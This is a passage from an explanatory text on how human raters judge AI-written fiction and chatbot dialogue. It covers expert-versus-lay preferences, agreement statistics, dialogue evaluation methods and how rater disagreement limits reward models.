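| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

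(The percentages for prompted text follow from the odds ratios by the arithmetic above. The experts' preference for human text is 73% here and not the 82.7% quoted earlier from Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who probably count the majority verdict on each pair. That would be 124 of the 150 pairs.)

With prompted models, the experts preferred the human text on quality by nearly three to one, while general readers leaned towards the AI text. Fine-tuning moved both groups towards the AI text, and general readers still favoured it by a wider margin than the experts did. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned text was much clearer on style than on quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%.

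This is strong evidence that the groups differ, but weaker evidence that AI writes better than people with MFAs. The human writers had to imitate someone else's voice and follow someone else's plot, which the fine-tuned models had been trained to do and the writers had not. The study also included only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each compared with three human ones. And 450 words is too short to show whether a writer can sustain a character or build to a satisfying ending.

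*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested longer texts, although the AI was translating rather than writing its own. Avid fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from new books. They chose the human translation in 522 of 772 close-reading judgements and in 19 of 30 judgements after reading the excerpts at length, though the second result isn't statistically significant. These readers weren't professionals, so people without professional training can also prefer human prose.

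The "Readers Prefer" study used three models from 2024, so its results for prompted text may not hold for current models. A newer test with professional judges is too small to be conclusive. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a model wrote scripts using writing skills it had learned from novels, and a professional screenwriter preferred its script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Chance alone would produce at least nine about 30% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a much larger test of general readers, a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared unlabeled AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

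### Why do the two groups disagree?

All the readers had to explain their choices in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one text was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The wording of the question may have widened this gap. Readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency described as natural and smooth writing. Smooth prose does well by that standard even when it is entirely predictable.

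Experts also disliked the features that make AI prose recognisable. Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The higher a prompted excerpt's score, the less often experts chose it. The odds of an expert choosing it on quality were about one-seventh as high at the highest possible score as at the lowest. General readers showed no such aversion, and the experts' aversion largely disappeared with the fine-tuned excerpts.

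Clichés account for part of this. The researchers had Claude list the clichés in each excerpt, then two researchers checked the list separately and kept only those they both accepted. In the prompted condition, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, it explained about 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the three stylistic features the researchers measured together explained only about a quarter of the link in the prompted condition, so most of what put the experts off remains unidentified. Some of it may have been suspicion of the source, a bias covered in a later section.

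#### Careless reading

Another explanation is that paid online readers don't read very carefully. There is good evidence for this from an earlier generation of models. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by the 2019 model GPT-2. No story was longer than 150 words. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable they were.

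The teachers rated the human stories higher than GPT-2's for coherence (4.38 to 3.73) and relevance (3.82 to 2.54), but saw no difference in grammar. When the crowd workers rated the two kinds of story separately, they gave them similar scores. For enjoyment, one batch of workers gave the human stories 3.37, and another batch gave GPT-2's 3.42.

Many of the workers can't have read the stories properly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each story, and one typically spent 13 seconds. The usual safeguards, such as requiring a high approval rate on past tasks, made little difference.

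Careless reading was part of the problem, but the crowd workers also lacked a standard to judge by. The teachers told interviewers that they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. When Karpinska and colleagues gave a new group of crowd workers a point of comparison by showing them a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, the workers rated the human story clearly higher for coherence, relevance and enjoyment.

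The teachers had rated all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so the order could have affected their scores. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with the order reversed, and another in which three new teachers rated the stories in a random mix. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories both times.

In the "Readers Prefer" study, Chakrabarty and colleagues guarded against careless readers by requiring written reasons and excluding anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. That minimum was lenient, since a pair could run to 900 words. But random clicking would move the vote toward an even split, so it doesn't explain why 70% of general readers' votes went to the fine-tuned model's text. Skimming might explain some of it, if smooth prose is easier to like when read quickly.

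#### Reading fourteen stories or four hundred

Ismayilzada and colleagues found an even sharper split. They asked 60 people from Prolific and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". On a five-point creativity scale, the two experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the models' on average, while the 96 non-experts rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher.

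The non-experts rated the models' stories higher than the human ones even though they could tell which were which 81% of the time (the experts managed 94%). Their ratings rose with the number of different words in a story, while the experts' ratings rose most with how much a story differed from the others written to the same three words. The models' stories scored badly on that measure. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

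Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complicated language looks creative to an untrained eye. Their study's design allows another explanation, because each expert read all 431 stories while the non-experts read about 14 each. A reader may think "in the heart of a bustling city" is a good opening until they have seen it a dozen times and recognise it as a formula. Some of what looks like trained taste may therefore come from reading a lot of AI prose, which a general reader could do too. No one has separated the two explanations here, but a researcher could do so by having general readers rate several hundred stories and checking whether their later ratings move closer to the experts'.

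### Does higher agreement mean better judgement?

The experts in the "Readers Prefer" study agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. If the raters' two options are counted as "human" and "AI", the kappas for quality imply that two experts chose the same text in about 77% of prompted pairs and 84% of fine-tuned pairs, compared with about 55% and 63% for two general readers. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts perceive quality while general readers guess.

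Agreement alone can't establish that, because people also agree when they apply the same crude rule. If a rating company taught Ines, Tom and Ruth to always choose the text with fewer adjectives, their kappa would be close to 1, but we would learn very little about the dog story from their votes.

Ismayilzada and colleagues measured raters' consistency with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as raters' scores converge. Across the questions, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 for non-experts and from 0.62 to 0.90 for experts. Three LLM judges were more consistent than either group, at 0.86 to 0.94 on every question except who wrote the story. They also preferred the models' stories by 1.85 points, a stronger preference than the non-experts showed. The human experts firmly rejected that verdict, so high agreement among raters does not prove that their judgement is good.

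Low agreement doesn't make ratings worthless either. The teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues didn't agree on which stories within either set were more enjoyable (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). Yet they gave the human stories a higher average rating for enjoyment, 3.69 compared with 2.96 for GPT-2's. The same may be true of the general readers, and a later section explains what a reward model can learn from votes like theirs.

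The best evidence for the experts' judgment is that their agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when the models were fine-tuned instead of prompted. With prompted models, the experts could have agreed by rejecting whatever sounded like ChatGPT. That rule would have helped much less with the fine-tuned excerpts, which Pangram almost never identified as AI. The experts' votes on those excerpts were also split fairly evenly between human and AI text, so they must have been responding to the individual excerpts. Their written reasons sometimes matched in detail. For one pair, two of the three experts objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti.

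Even this doesn't show that they were right, since people who studied in similar workshops may have learned to object to the same metaphors. To separate good judgement from shared training, researchers need a check from outside the group. Karpinska and colleagues could use human-written stories as that check, because GPT-2 strayed so far from its prompts that a rater who couldn't tell its stories from the human ones was clearly missing something. Researchers have no such check when they compare two polished passages in the style of Margaret Atwood.

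Some disagreement comes from mistakes rather than taste. When two of the teachers met to discuss 60 stories on which they had differed most, they first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating because of a lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. The researchers left enjoyment out of the meeting because they considered it too subjective to settle by discussion.

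### Whose taste should count?

The argument for using professionals is that they notice flaws a developer would want to fix, and can explain them. A complaint about a dead metaphor or a character with no inner life is more useful than a remark that the other text flowed better. Professionals may also anticipate what ordinary users will come to dislike. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story every night will eventually read as many of its stories as the experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study did, and may tire of the same phrases. No study described here followed readers long enough to test this.

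The case against professional raters is that they may represent one school's taste. The 28 experts in the "Readers Prefer" study were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and came mostly from a few prestigious writing programmes. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the choice by noting how many prizewinning American authors have an MFA. But that also shows how much the programmes have shaped the standards their graduates judge by. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the critic Mark McGurl, who calls the rise of these programmes the most important event in postwar American literary history. By his account, their slogan was "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s, and then became "Find your voice". Ratings from graduates of different periods might well produce different reward models.

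Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts after revealing that an AI had written some of the excerpts they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their criteria for good writing.

General readers' judgments matter because these readers make up most of the audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their college-educated readers broadly representative of people who buy books. A developer who trains a model to please only 28 writers needs a reason to ignore everyone else, and it is hard to argue that the writers know better when the product is light entertainment. But people who buy a novel choose it themselves and spend hours reading it, while paid participants are given two short excerpts and a box for comments. Their votes measure which excerpt makes the better first impression, which may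 be a poor guide to what they would want to read for a whole evening.

General readers also cost less. The experts received $75 for ten judgements of quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The difference can be smaller with other professionals. Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers $144 to rate 200 stories and teachers $187.50 for the same task.

If a developer pools everyone's votes, the larger group will decide the result. The "Readers Prefer" study had 3 experts and 19 general readers for each prompted pair. Their pooled votes on quality would favour the AI text by about 53% to 47%, even though the experts rejected it by nearly three to one. The same can happen with the dog story, where Ruth preferred the funeral opening. If she is a magazine editor and the other two raters are crowd workers, a 2–1 vote for the vet's counter hides a disagreement that would matter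 to a literary magazine.

Developers can avoid this fairly easily by recording which kind of rater cast each vote. They can then weight the groups differently for different products, as with the criteria in the previous section. A children's reading app, for example, has little reason to follow the taste of Iowa graduates. For a general chatbot, the evidence supports using general readers to find out what appeals at first sight and professionals to find out what has become formulaic, but it doesn't support treating either group's votes as a measure of quality in general.

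## Why is open-ended dialogue hard to rate?

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot about the dog he inherited from his brother, who died last month. He says the dog won't eat, not even chicken. The chatbot offers its condolences, adds that dogs grieve too, and asks whether a vet has seen her. He says a vet saw her yesterday and found nothing wrong. The chatbot says this must be a relief and asks whether he'd like to talk about his brother. He says he would rather just get the dog to eat. The chatbot says that makes sense, and that a little warm chicken often tempts a dog who is off her food. He says she only sniffed at it. The chatbot says this sounds worrying, suggests that perhaps a vet should look at her, and asks how he is coping without his brother.

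Each of the chatbot's four replies fits the message before it. But anyone who reads the whole conversation will notice that the chatbot recommended the food the user had already tried, told him to go back to the vet he had just seen, and returned to the one subject he had declined to discuss.

Good qualities can also take several turns to appear. In a published conversation with Google's chatbot Meena, the user remarked that cows are smart. Meena replied that one had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences". When the user asked about horses, it answered that they go to "Hayvard". A rater who saw only that last reply might take "Hayvard" for a typo.

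Even a single reply is hard to judge, because many different replies would be reasonable. A reply to the man's first message could offer sympathy, give feeding advice, or ask about the vet or his brother. A rater who prefers one is partly guessing what the man wants.

Users can rate their own conversations with a chatbot, since they know whether it helped them. But each user also steers the conversation, so no other rater will have had the same one. Outside raters can all read the same transcript, which makes it possible to measure their agreement, but they have to guess whether the chatbot helped the user.

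### Labelling one reply at a time

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, evaluated Meena by asking raters yes/no questions about each reply. Raters first judge whether the reply makes sense in context. They should answer no if anything seems off, including a contradiction of something said earlier. If the reply makes sense, they then judge whether it is specific. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who says they love tennis, but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks.

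The researchers showed why raters need the second question, whether a reply is specific, by building a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But they found none of the trivial bot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two percentages put DialoGPT ahead, 51% to 35%.

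Raters used these labels in two settings. In the fixed test, five crowd workers judged each reply to 1,477 prepared openings of up to three messages. In the free test, people chatted with the bot for 14 to 28 turns and labelled its replies themselves.

On the fixed test, the crowd workers agreed on 76% of labels for sensibleness and 66% for specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.42 and 0.30, respectively. Agreement was low even though the researchers had chosen these two questions partly because more subjective ones produced even less. Yet when they repeated the evaluation seven times with new replies, Meena's overall score varied by only about two percentage points on the fixed test and one on the free test, because errors in individual labels mostly cancel out over thousands of labels.

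The fixed test could not detect the chatbot's problem in the dog conversation, because three messages reach only as far as its second reply and the problem starts with the third. Meena had this problem too. About a third of free conversations with its basic version repeated an earlier turn towards the end, and in one it kept saying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the user accused it of lying. When the researchers added a rule that blocked such repeats, the combined score in free conversation rose from 74% to 79%, so people who labelled their own chats had evidently noticed at least some of the repeats.

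The average also gives every reply the same weight. If a chatbot writes 14 replies, a minor slip about a date lowers its sensibleness score by 7 points, as much as a reply that contradicts everything before it.

Google added a third label, interestingness, for its next chatbot, LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, observed that "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" is a sensible and specific answer to how to throw a ball. They therefore also asked whether a reply was interesting, meaning that it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Five other crowd workers, who hadn't taken part in the conversation, judged each reply, and it needed three yes votes to pass.

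Raters answered the questions in a fixed order, so a reply they didn't find sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting. This stops nonsense from being rated as witty, but it also penalises a joke that a rater fails to get. LaMDA's replies scored higher on interestingness than replies written by crowd workers. Thoppilan and colleagues give this result little weight because the workers had little training and no incentive to write interesting replies.

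They tested LaMDA on the same short openings, so the new label did not help detect faults that build up over a conversation. For chatbots playing a part, they separately checked whether a reply was something a character in that role would say. This differs from consistency with earlier replies, because a chatbot playing a pirate could avoid contradicting itself without ever sounding like a pirate.

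Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) applied Meena's two labels to a chatbot with a fixed role, but warned against exact comparison with Meena because the chatbot's role and the language of the questions were different.

### Comparing whole conversations

One remedy is to show raters whole conversations. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced a method in which an onlooker reads two complete conversations side by side, each between a person and a different chatbot. The chatbots' lines are in colour and the people's are in grey, because the rater should judge only the chatbots. The rater then answers one question by choosing a chatbot. As with stories, a forced choice keeps differences in strictness between raters from affecting the result. Those differences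 had often left studies using 1-to-5 scores unable to tell two chatbots apart.

The researchers chose the wording by testing 13 questions on about 20 raters each and measuring what share picked the more popular answer. The share was 87.5% for "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and up to 86.7% when raters were asked which speaker was more interesting, but only 69.6% when they were asked which was more boring.

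These figures are weak evidence of how far raters agree in ordinary use. All the raters for a given task judged the same handpicked pair, a person and a weak, repetitive chatbot, and the person was expected to win. With 20 votes per question, the gap between 87% and 70% is also only three or four people. The votes were much closer when Li and colleagues compared real contenders. On the long-conversation question, raters preferred the human speaker to the best chatbot only 53% of the time. A close vote doesn't make the method bad, since the two speakers may be almost equally appealing, but the 87.5% shouldn't be quoted as the method's reliability.

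Raters who compare whole conversations can notice the repeated advice about the vet, but their votes don't show which reply made a conversation lose. Finding that out requires reading the short justifications that the researchers encouraged raters to write. The two conversations also cover different topics, and a dull human partner can still bore a rater even when that partner's messages are shown in grey.

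Collecting conversations with people is expensive, so Li and colleagues also had each chatbot talk to itself and showed raters the result. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used these self-chats for some design decisions and conversations with people for the final stage. Self-chat is good for exposing a bot that repeats itself. It is less useful for testing how a bot responds when a user changes the subject or gets upset, because the bot in the user's place may never write such messages.

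*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of collecting human judgements of dialogue and found that none was best overall. Rating individual replies worked well when the difference between two chatbots showed in almost any reply, while comparing whole conversations worked better when the difference took several turns to appear.

### Counting faults

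Raters could also record what went wrong instead of how good the conversation was. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) took this approach with ABC-Eval, which has 16 yes/no labels for specific behaviours, but found that few crowd workers passed the training for the task. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) describes the ABC-Eval dataset as 400 conversations between people and four chatbots, with agreement between raters (alpha) between roughly 0.3 and 0.8 depending on the behaviour.

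Like any rubric, a list of faults misses whatever its writers left out, and a conversation with none of the listed faults may still be one nobody would want to have. In the dog conversation, a rater could mark the chatbot down for repeating itself and forgetting what the user had said. The list might have no label for reopening a subject the user had asked to leave alone, although a rater could call that a lack of empathy.

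Mendonça and colleagues used eight such labels and an overall score from 1 to 5. Language models played both the user and the chatbot, in conversations of at most ten turns, and the researchers selected 100 of these in each of six languages. The raters were graduates in linguistics or computational linguistics with experience of similar work. Four of the languages had two raters each, and those pairs agreed on more than 89% of labels on average. Averaging the published figures for the four languages gives this picture:

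| Fault | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 95% | 0.80 |
| Unsafe | 96% | 0.65 |
| Lacks common sense | 96% | 0.56 |
| Uninterpretable | 88% | 0.51 |
| Lacks empathy | 93% | 0.45 |
| Incoherent | 80% | 0.42 |
| Irrelevant | 83% | 0.35 |
| Repetitive | 83% | 0.34 |

Raters agreed less about repetition than about factual or safety faults by either measure. In one German conversation from the collection, an amateur astronomer came home from a long night of observing and mentioned needing a shower. The chatbot told him several times that he had earned it, and also recommended a weather app that no longer exists. Raters were allowed to look up whether the app existed, but when the repetition became annoying was a matter of opinion. In interviews afterwards, several raters attributed their disagreements to this difference in tolerance for repetition.

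#### Why 97% agreement can mean very little

Some faults rank quite differently in the table's two columns. Raw agreement on empathy was 93%, but its alpha was only 0.45. Most conversations don't have this fault, so two raters who label nearly everything "fine" will agree nearly all the time by chance.

The French raters are an extreme case. They agreed on whether the chatbot was repetitive in 97 of 100 conversations, but their alpha was 0.39. Only one pattern of votes fits both figures: both raters flagged one conversation, only one rater flagged each of three others, and both passed the remaining 96. They therefore agreed on only one of the four conversations where either saw a problem.

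The English raters' figures can be unpacked in the same way:

| Fault, in 100 English conversations | Both raters flagged it | Only one flagged it | Neither flagged it | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 10 | 6 | 84 | 94% | 0.74 |
| Repetitive | 9 | 24 | 67 | 76% | 0.28 |

The same two people read the same conversations. They agreed that a conversation was repetitive about as often as they agreed that one was factually wrong, but they disagreed about repetition four times as often as about factual errors. A developer who wants examples of repetitive conversations can be fairly confident of the nine that both readers called repetitive, but has to decide what to do about the 24 that only one did.

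Faults were unusually common in this collection because Mendonça and colleagues picked conversations in which GPT-4.1 had detected them. An ordinary sample would contain fewer faults, and raw agreement would be even higher. The selection probably also favours faults that are easy to spot, since GPT-4.1 had spotted them.

Meena's researchers found a similar effect when they evaluated XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot. Raters agreed more often about whether its replies were specific (81%) than about whether they were sensible (77%), but alpha was lower for specificity (0.40) than for sensibleness (0.54). Only 17% of XiaoIce's replies were specific, so raters who always answered no would have agreed perfectly with each other and with most of the real labels.

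Many developers still report rater agreement only as a raw percentage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report this agreement, criticises the InstructGPT study for reporting 72–77% agreement without correcting for chance.

LLM judges also have trouble with the subtler faults. Mendonça and colleagues gave 12 models the same instructions as the human raters. The models were good at recognising faultless conversations and detecting factual errors, but even the best did poorly at detecting a lack of empathy or common sense. The highest correlation between a model's overall scores and people's was 0.49.

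### Asking the person who had the conversation

Someone who only reads a conversation can't know whether the user felt better afterwards. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) therefore had crowd workers hold the conversations themselves and score them immediately afterwards. Earlier competitions had tried this but discarded the results because too many of the conversations were senseless or offensive.

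Each worker chatted with six bots in random order, sending at least ten messages to each. After every chat, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot kept repeating itself. To catch careless raters, one of the six bots gave random replies with stray phrases spliced in. If a worker didn't score it significantly below the other five, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed this check.

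This is a neat way to catch careless raters when there is no correct answer. It checks whether workers notice that one of their own conversations was gibberish, so they don't have to agree with one another.

The researchers then corrected for strictness:

standardised score = (score − that rater's average) / that rater's standard deviation

Suppose Tom's scores average 40 and Ruth's average 80, both with a standard deviation of 10. If Tom gives a chatbot 55 and Ruth gives it 75, Ruth appears to have liked it more from the raw scores. But Tom's standardised score is +1.5 and Ruth's is −0.5, because 55 is high for Tom and 75 is low for Ruth.

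Ji and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice, mostly with different conversation topics because workers chose their own. The average scores of the ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. Scores on the individual statements also replicated well, except for the one about how robotic the chatbot seemed, which correlated at 0.646. Within pairs of workers who had passed the screening and talked to the same bots, ratings typically correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7, while agreement between workers who had failed was close to random.

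The 0.969 is impressive, but it measures how consistently a large crowd ranks ten chatbots, not how reliable any one score is. Some of the ten were also very weak, which makes the order easier to reproduce. When the researchers tested which chatbots were significantly better than which others, the two runs agreed on 82% of pairs. That is good enough for choosing between chatbots, but not necessarily for training a reward model, which learns from judgements of particular conversations, where the errors haven't cancelled out.

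The screening is also limited, because a worker who can spot gibberish may still be bad at noticing that a chatbot is cold or slightly condescending.

Ratings of a conversation depend on who the raters are and what they are asked. Ji and colleagues cite the first Alexa Prize, a competition for voice chatbots, in which Amazon employees scored conversations 20% lower than ordinary users did, but the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people marked the replies that made no sense or could have suited any conversation, then rated the whole chat. They found one model more fluent, sensible, humanlike and interesting than another, whose replies were more specific to what they had said. They were about equally inclined to keep talking to both.

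This matters most for companion chatbots, which are meant to make people want to come back. XiaoIce was designed for long-term engagement, and volunteers who chatted with it for the Meena study reported that it showed empathy and personality. But it scored 31% on the average of sensibleness and specificity, the lowest of the chatbots compared. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out empathy and put XiaoIce at a disadvantage. They also couldn't reset its memory between users, which made its replies worse. None of the methods above lasts longer than an afternoon, and someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year might rate it quite differently from a volunteer using it for the first time.

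### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

The raters in these studies may not have known enough about good conversation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested experts. Three certified psychiatrists judged 360 replies to invented messages about mental health, which ranged from mild worries to suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies.

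The rubric had eight factors, each with five described levels. The factors included empathy, correctness, the severity of any potential harm, and boundaries (how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of an AI). The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, rating practice examples, and discussing where their ratings differed. They then rated all 360 replies separately, without knowing which model had written them.

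The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Averaging their scores raised the correlations only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.203 to 0.209.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most on topics where a bad reply could do the most damage. On the five-point scale, their scores differed from the group's average by about 0.60 for replies about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

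Chance doesn't explain the psychiatrists' disagreement. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Interviews showed that this was because C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, while A was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested getting help. Both had understood the rubric, and more work on its wording wouldn't have settled which of them was right.

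The psychiatrists also differed in what they looked for first. A asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. C gave most weight to culture, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

Some of the low agreement is plain strictness, which both statistics count as disagreement. Ji and colleagues' standardisation would remove that part. But it can't recover a ranking from 332 identical scores, and asking C to compare pairs on boundaries would mostly have produced ties. (C's view of harm is harder to interpret. The rubric makes 5 the best score on every factor, yet Jafari and colleagues read C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger.)

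Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and each rated every reply only once, so we don't know whether they would give the same ratings again. Low agreement is also normal in psychiatry. In field trials of the current American diagnostic manual, kappas for different diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, even though the clinicians saw patients in person. The study does show that expertise and a detailed rubric aren't enough to produce agreement about a sensitive reply. It is less certain that this holds for lighter conversation, where less is at stake and there are fewer rival schools of thought.

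The psychiatrists blamed part of the problem on the task. They saw one message and one reply, with no age, history or circumstances, and B pointed out that each of them might be imagining a different patient. A longer conversation would fill in some of that. By the man's third message about the dog, it is clear that he wants practical help, which his first message left open. Jafari and colleagues expect that more context could help, but also that it could give raters new things to disagree about. Raters still wouldn't see what happens afterwards. As A noted, telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive on the day but delay treatment for years.

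## When raters disagree, what should a reward model learn?

Ines and Tom chose the opening at the vet's counter, and Ruth chose the funeral. Ruth may have clicked the wrong button, taken "better" to mean "more moving", or been in a gloomy mood that day, or she may always like long paragraphs about rain. The dataset records the same vote in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. A developer should discard a wrong click and rewrite an unclear question. Moods even out if enough people vote. A lasting preference will remain even with more votes, and a reward model that averages Ruth's and Tom's preferences may match neither.

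### Mistake, mood or taste?

Researchers can detect careless rating by including questions with a known answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and a few pairs contained the same response twice. Of the 48 ratings of those pairs, 46 were the maximum of 5 and none was below 4. The raters also saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses swapped, and never changed a rating by more than one point. They were evidently careful and consistent, so their disagreements probably came from reading the texts differently.

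People seem less consistent when they say what they prefer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice 68% of the time. Choices they had marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Experts also change their own scores over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had nine experts score business proposals, then score some of them again about three months later. Of the repeated scores, 37.5% stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't report how many scores were repeated, and the percentages suggest it could be as few as eight.

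Repeat ratings also help separate passing moods from lasting differences in taste. If Ruth contradicts herself as often as she contradicts Tom, their disagreement may be only noise, but if she is much more consistent with herself than with him, they have different tastes. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* applied this test to photographs that people rated twice. Ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87 within raters and 0.79 between them, so raters shared almost all of the stable variation. For dominance the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so personal standards could explain much of the stable variation. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, personal taste accounted for between 59% and 75% of the stable variation in how much people liked a voice.

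None of the fiction studies described here allows the same calculation, but literary taste may be less private than that. The critic I. A. Richards gave 13 poems to about 100 literature students and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* reports that later researchers reanalysed his data, ran new studies with his poems, and found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales. "Significant" here means only that readers agreed more than they would by chance.

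Researchers need written reasons or interviews to detect an unclear instruction, because a rater who repeats a rating may misunderstand the instruction the same way twice. That is how they discovered that the psychiatrists in the previous section had different ideas of what a good reply must contain. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tried another approach with experts who judged long answers to scientific questions. When an expert and an LLM judge disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, the researchers showed the expert the judge's reasons. The expert could then keep their verdict, switch, or accept both verdicts as reasonable. Experts who had written the question tended to accept both, while those with less specialised knowledge switched more often. Switching suggests that the expert had overlooked something, though they may also have deferred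 to a confident explanation.

The same experts ranked whole answers, which took them 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three. Two experts agreed on 55% of the resulting pairs, counting it as disagreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. (Hwang and colleagues say that half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but it could raise it to 77.5% at most, so they may have given full credit.) Ratings on separate criteria explain some of the disagreement. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about whether the citations supported the claims.

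#### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two large datasets of responses to chatbot users. MultiPref has 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight. Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair:

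| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, which some raters may miss | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The other causes concern refusals, such as whether the chatbot should have declined to answer. Someone who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" might have wanted a talking database or a working command prompt, and raters disagreed about which response fit the request. The examples of differences in aesthetic taste include two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

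Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes, but their evidence only partly supports this. A difference in length between two responses doesn't prove that a rater who chose the longer one would do so again. The researchers also agreed only moderately about what caused the disagreements, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, random error alone is unlikely to produce so many contested pairs with an obvious difference in style.

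### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a share p of readers prefers opening A. A reward model that gives each text one score for everybody has to predict the same choice for everybody. If it predicts A, it is right about a share p of the readers, and if it predicts B, it is right about 1 − p. Its accuracy on this pair therefore can't exceed:

max(p, 1 − p)

With a 60–40 split, the best possible model is right 60% of the time, however large it is and however much data it has.

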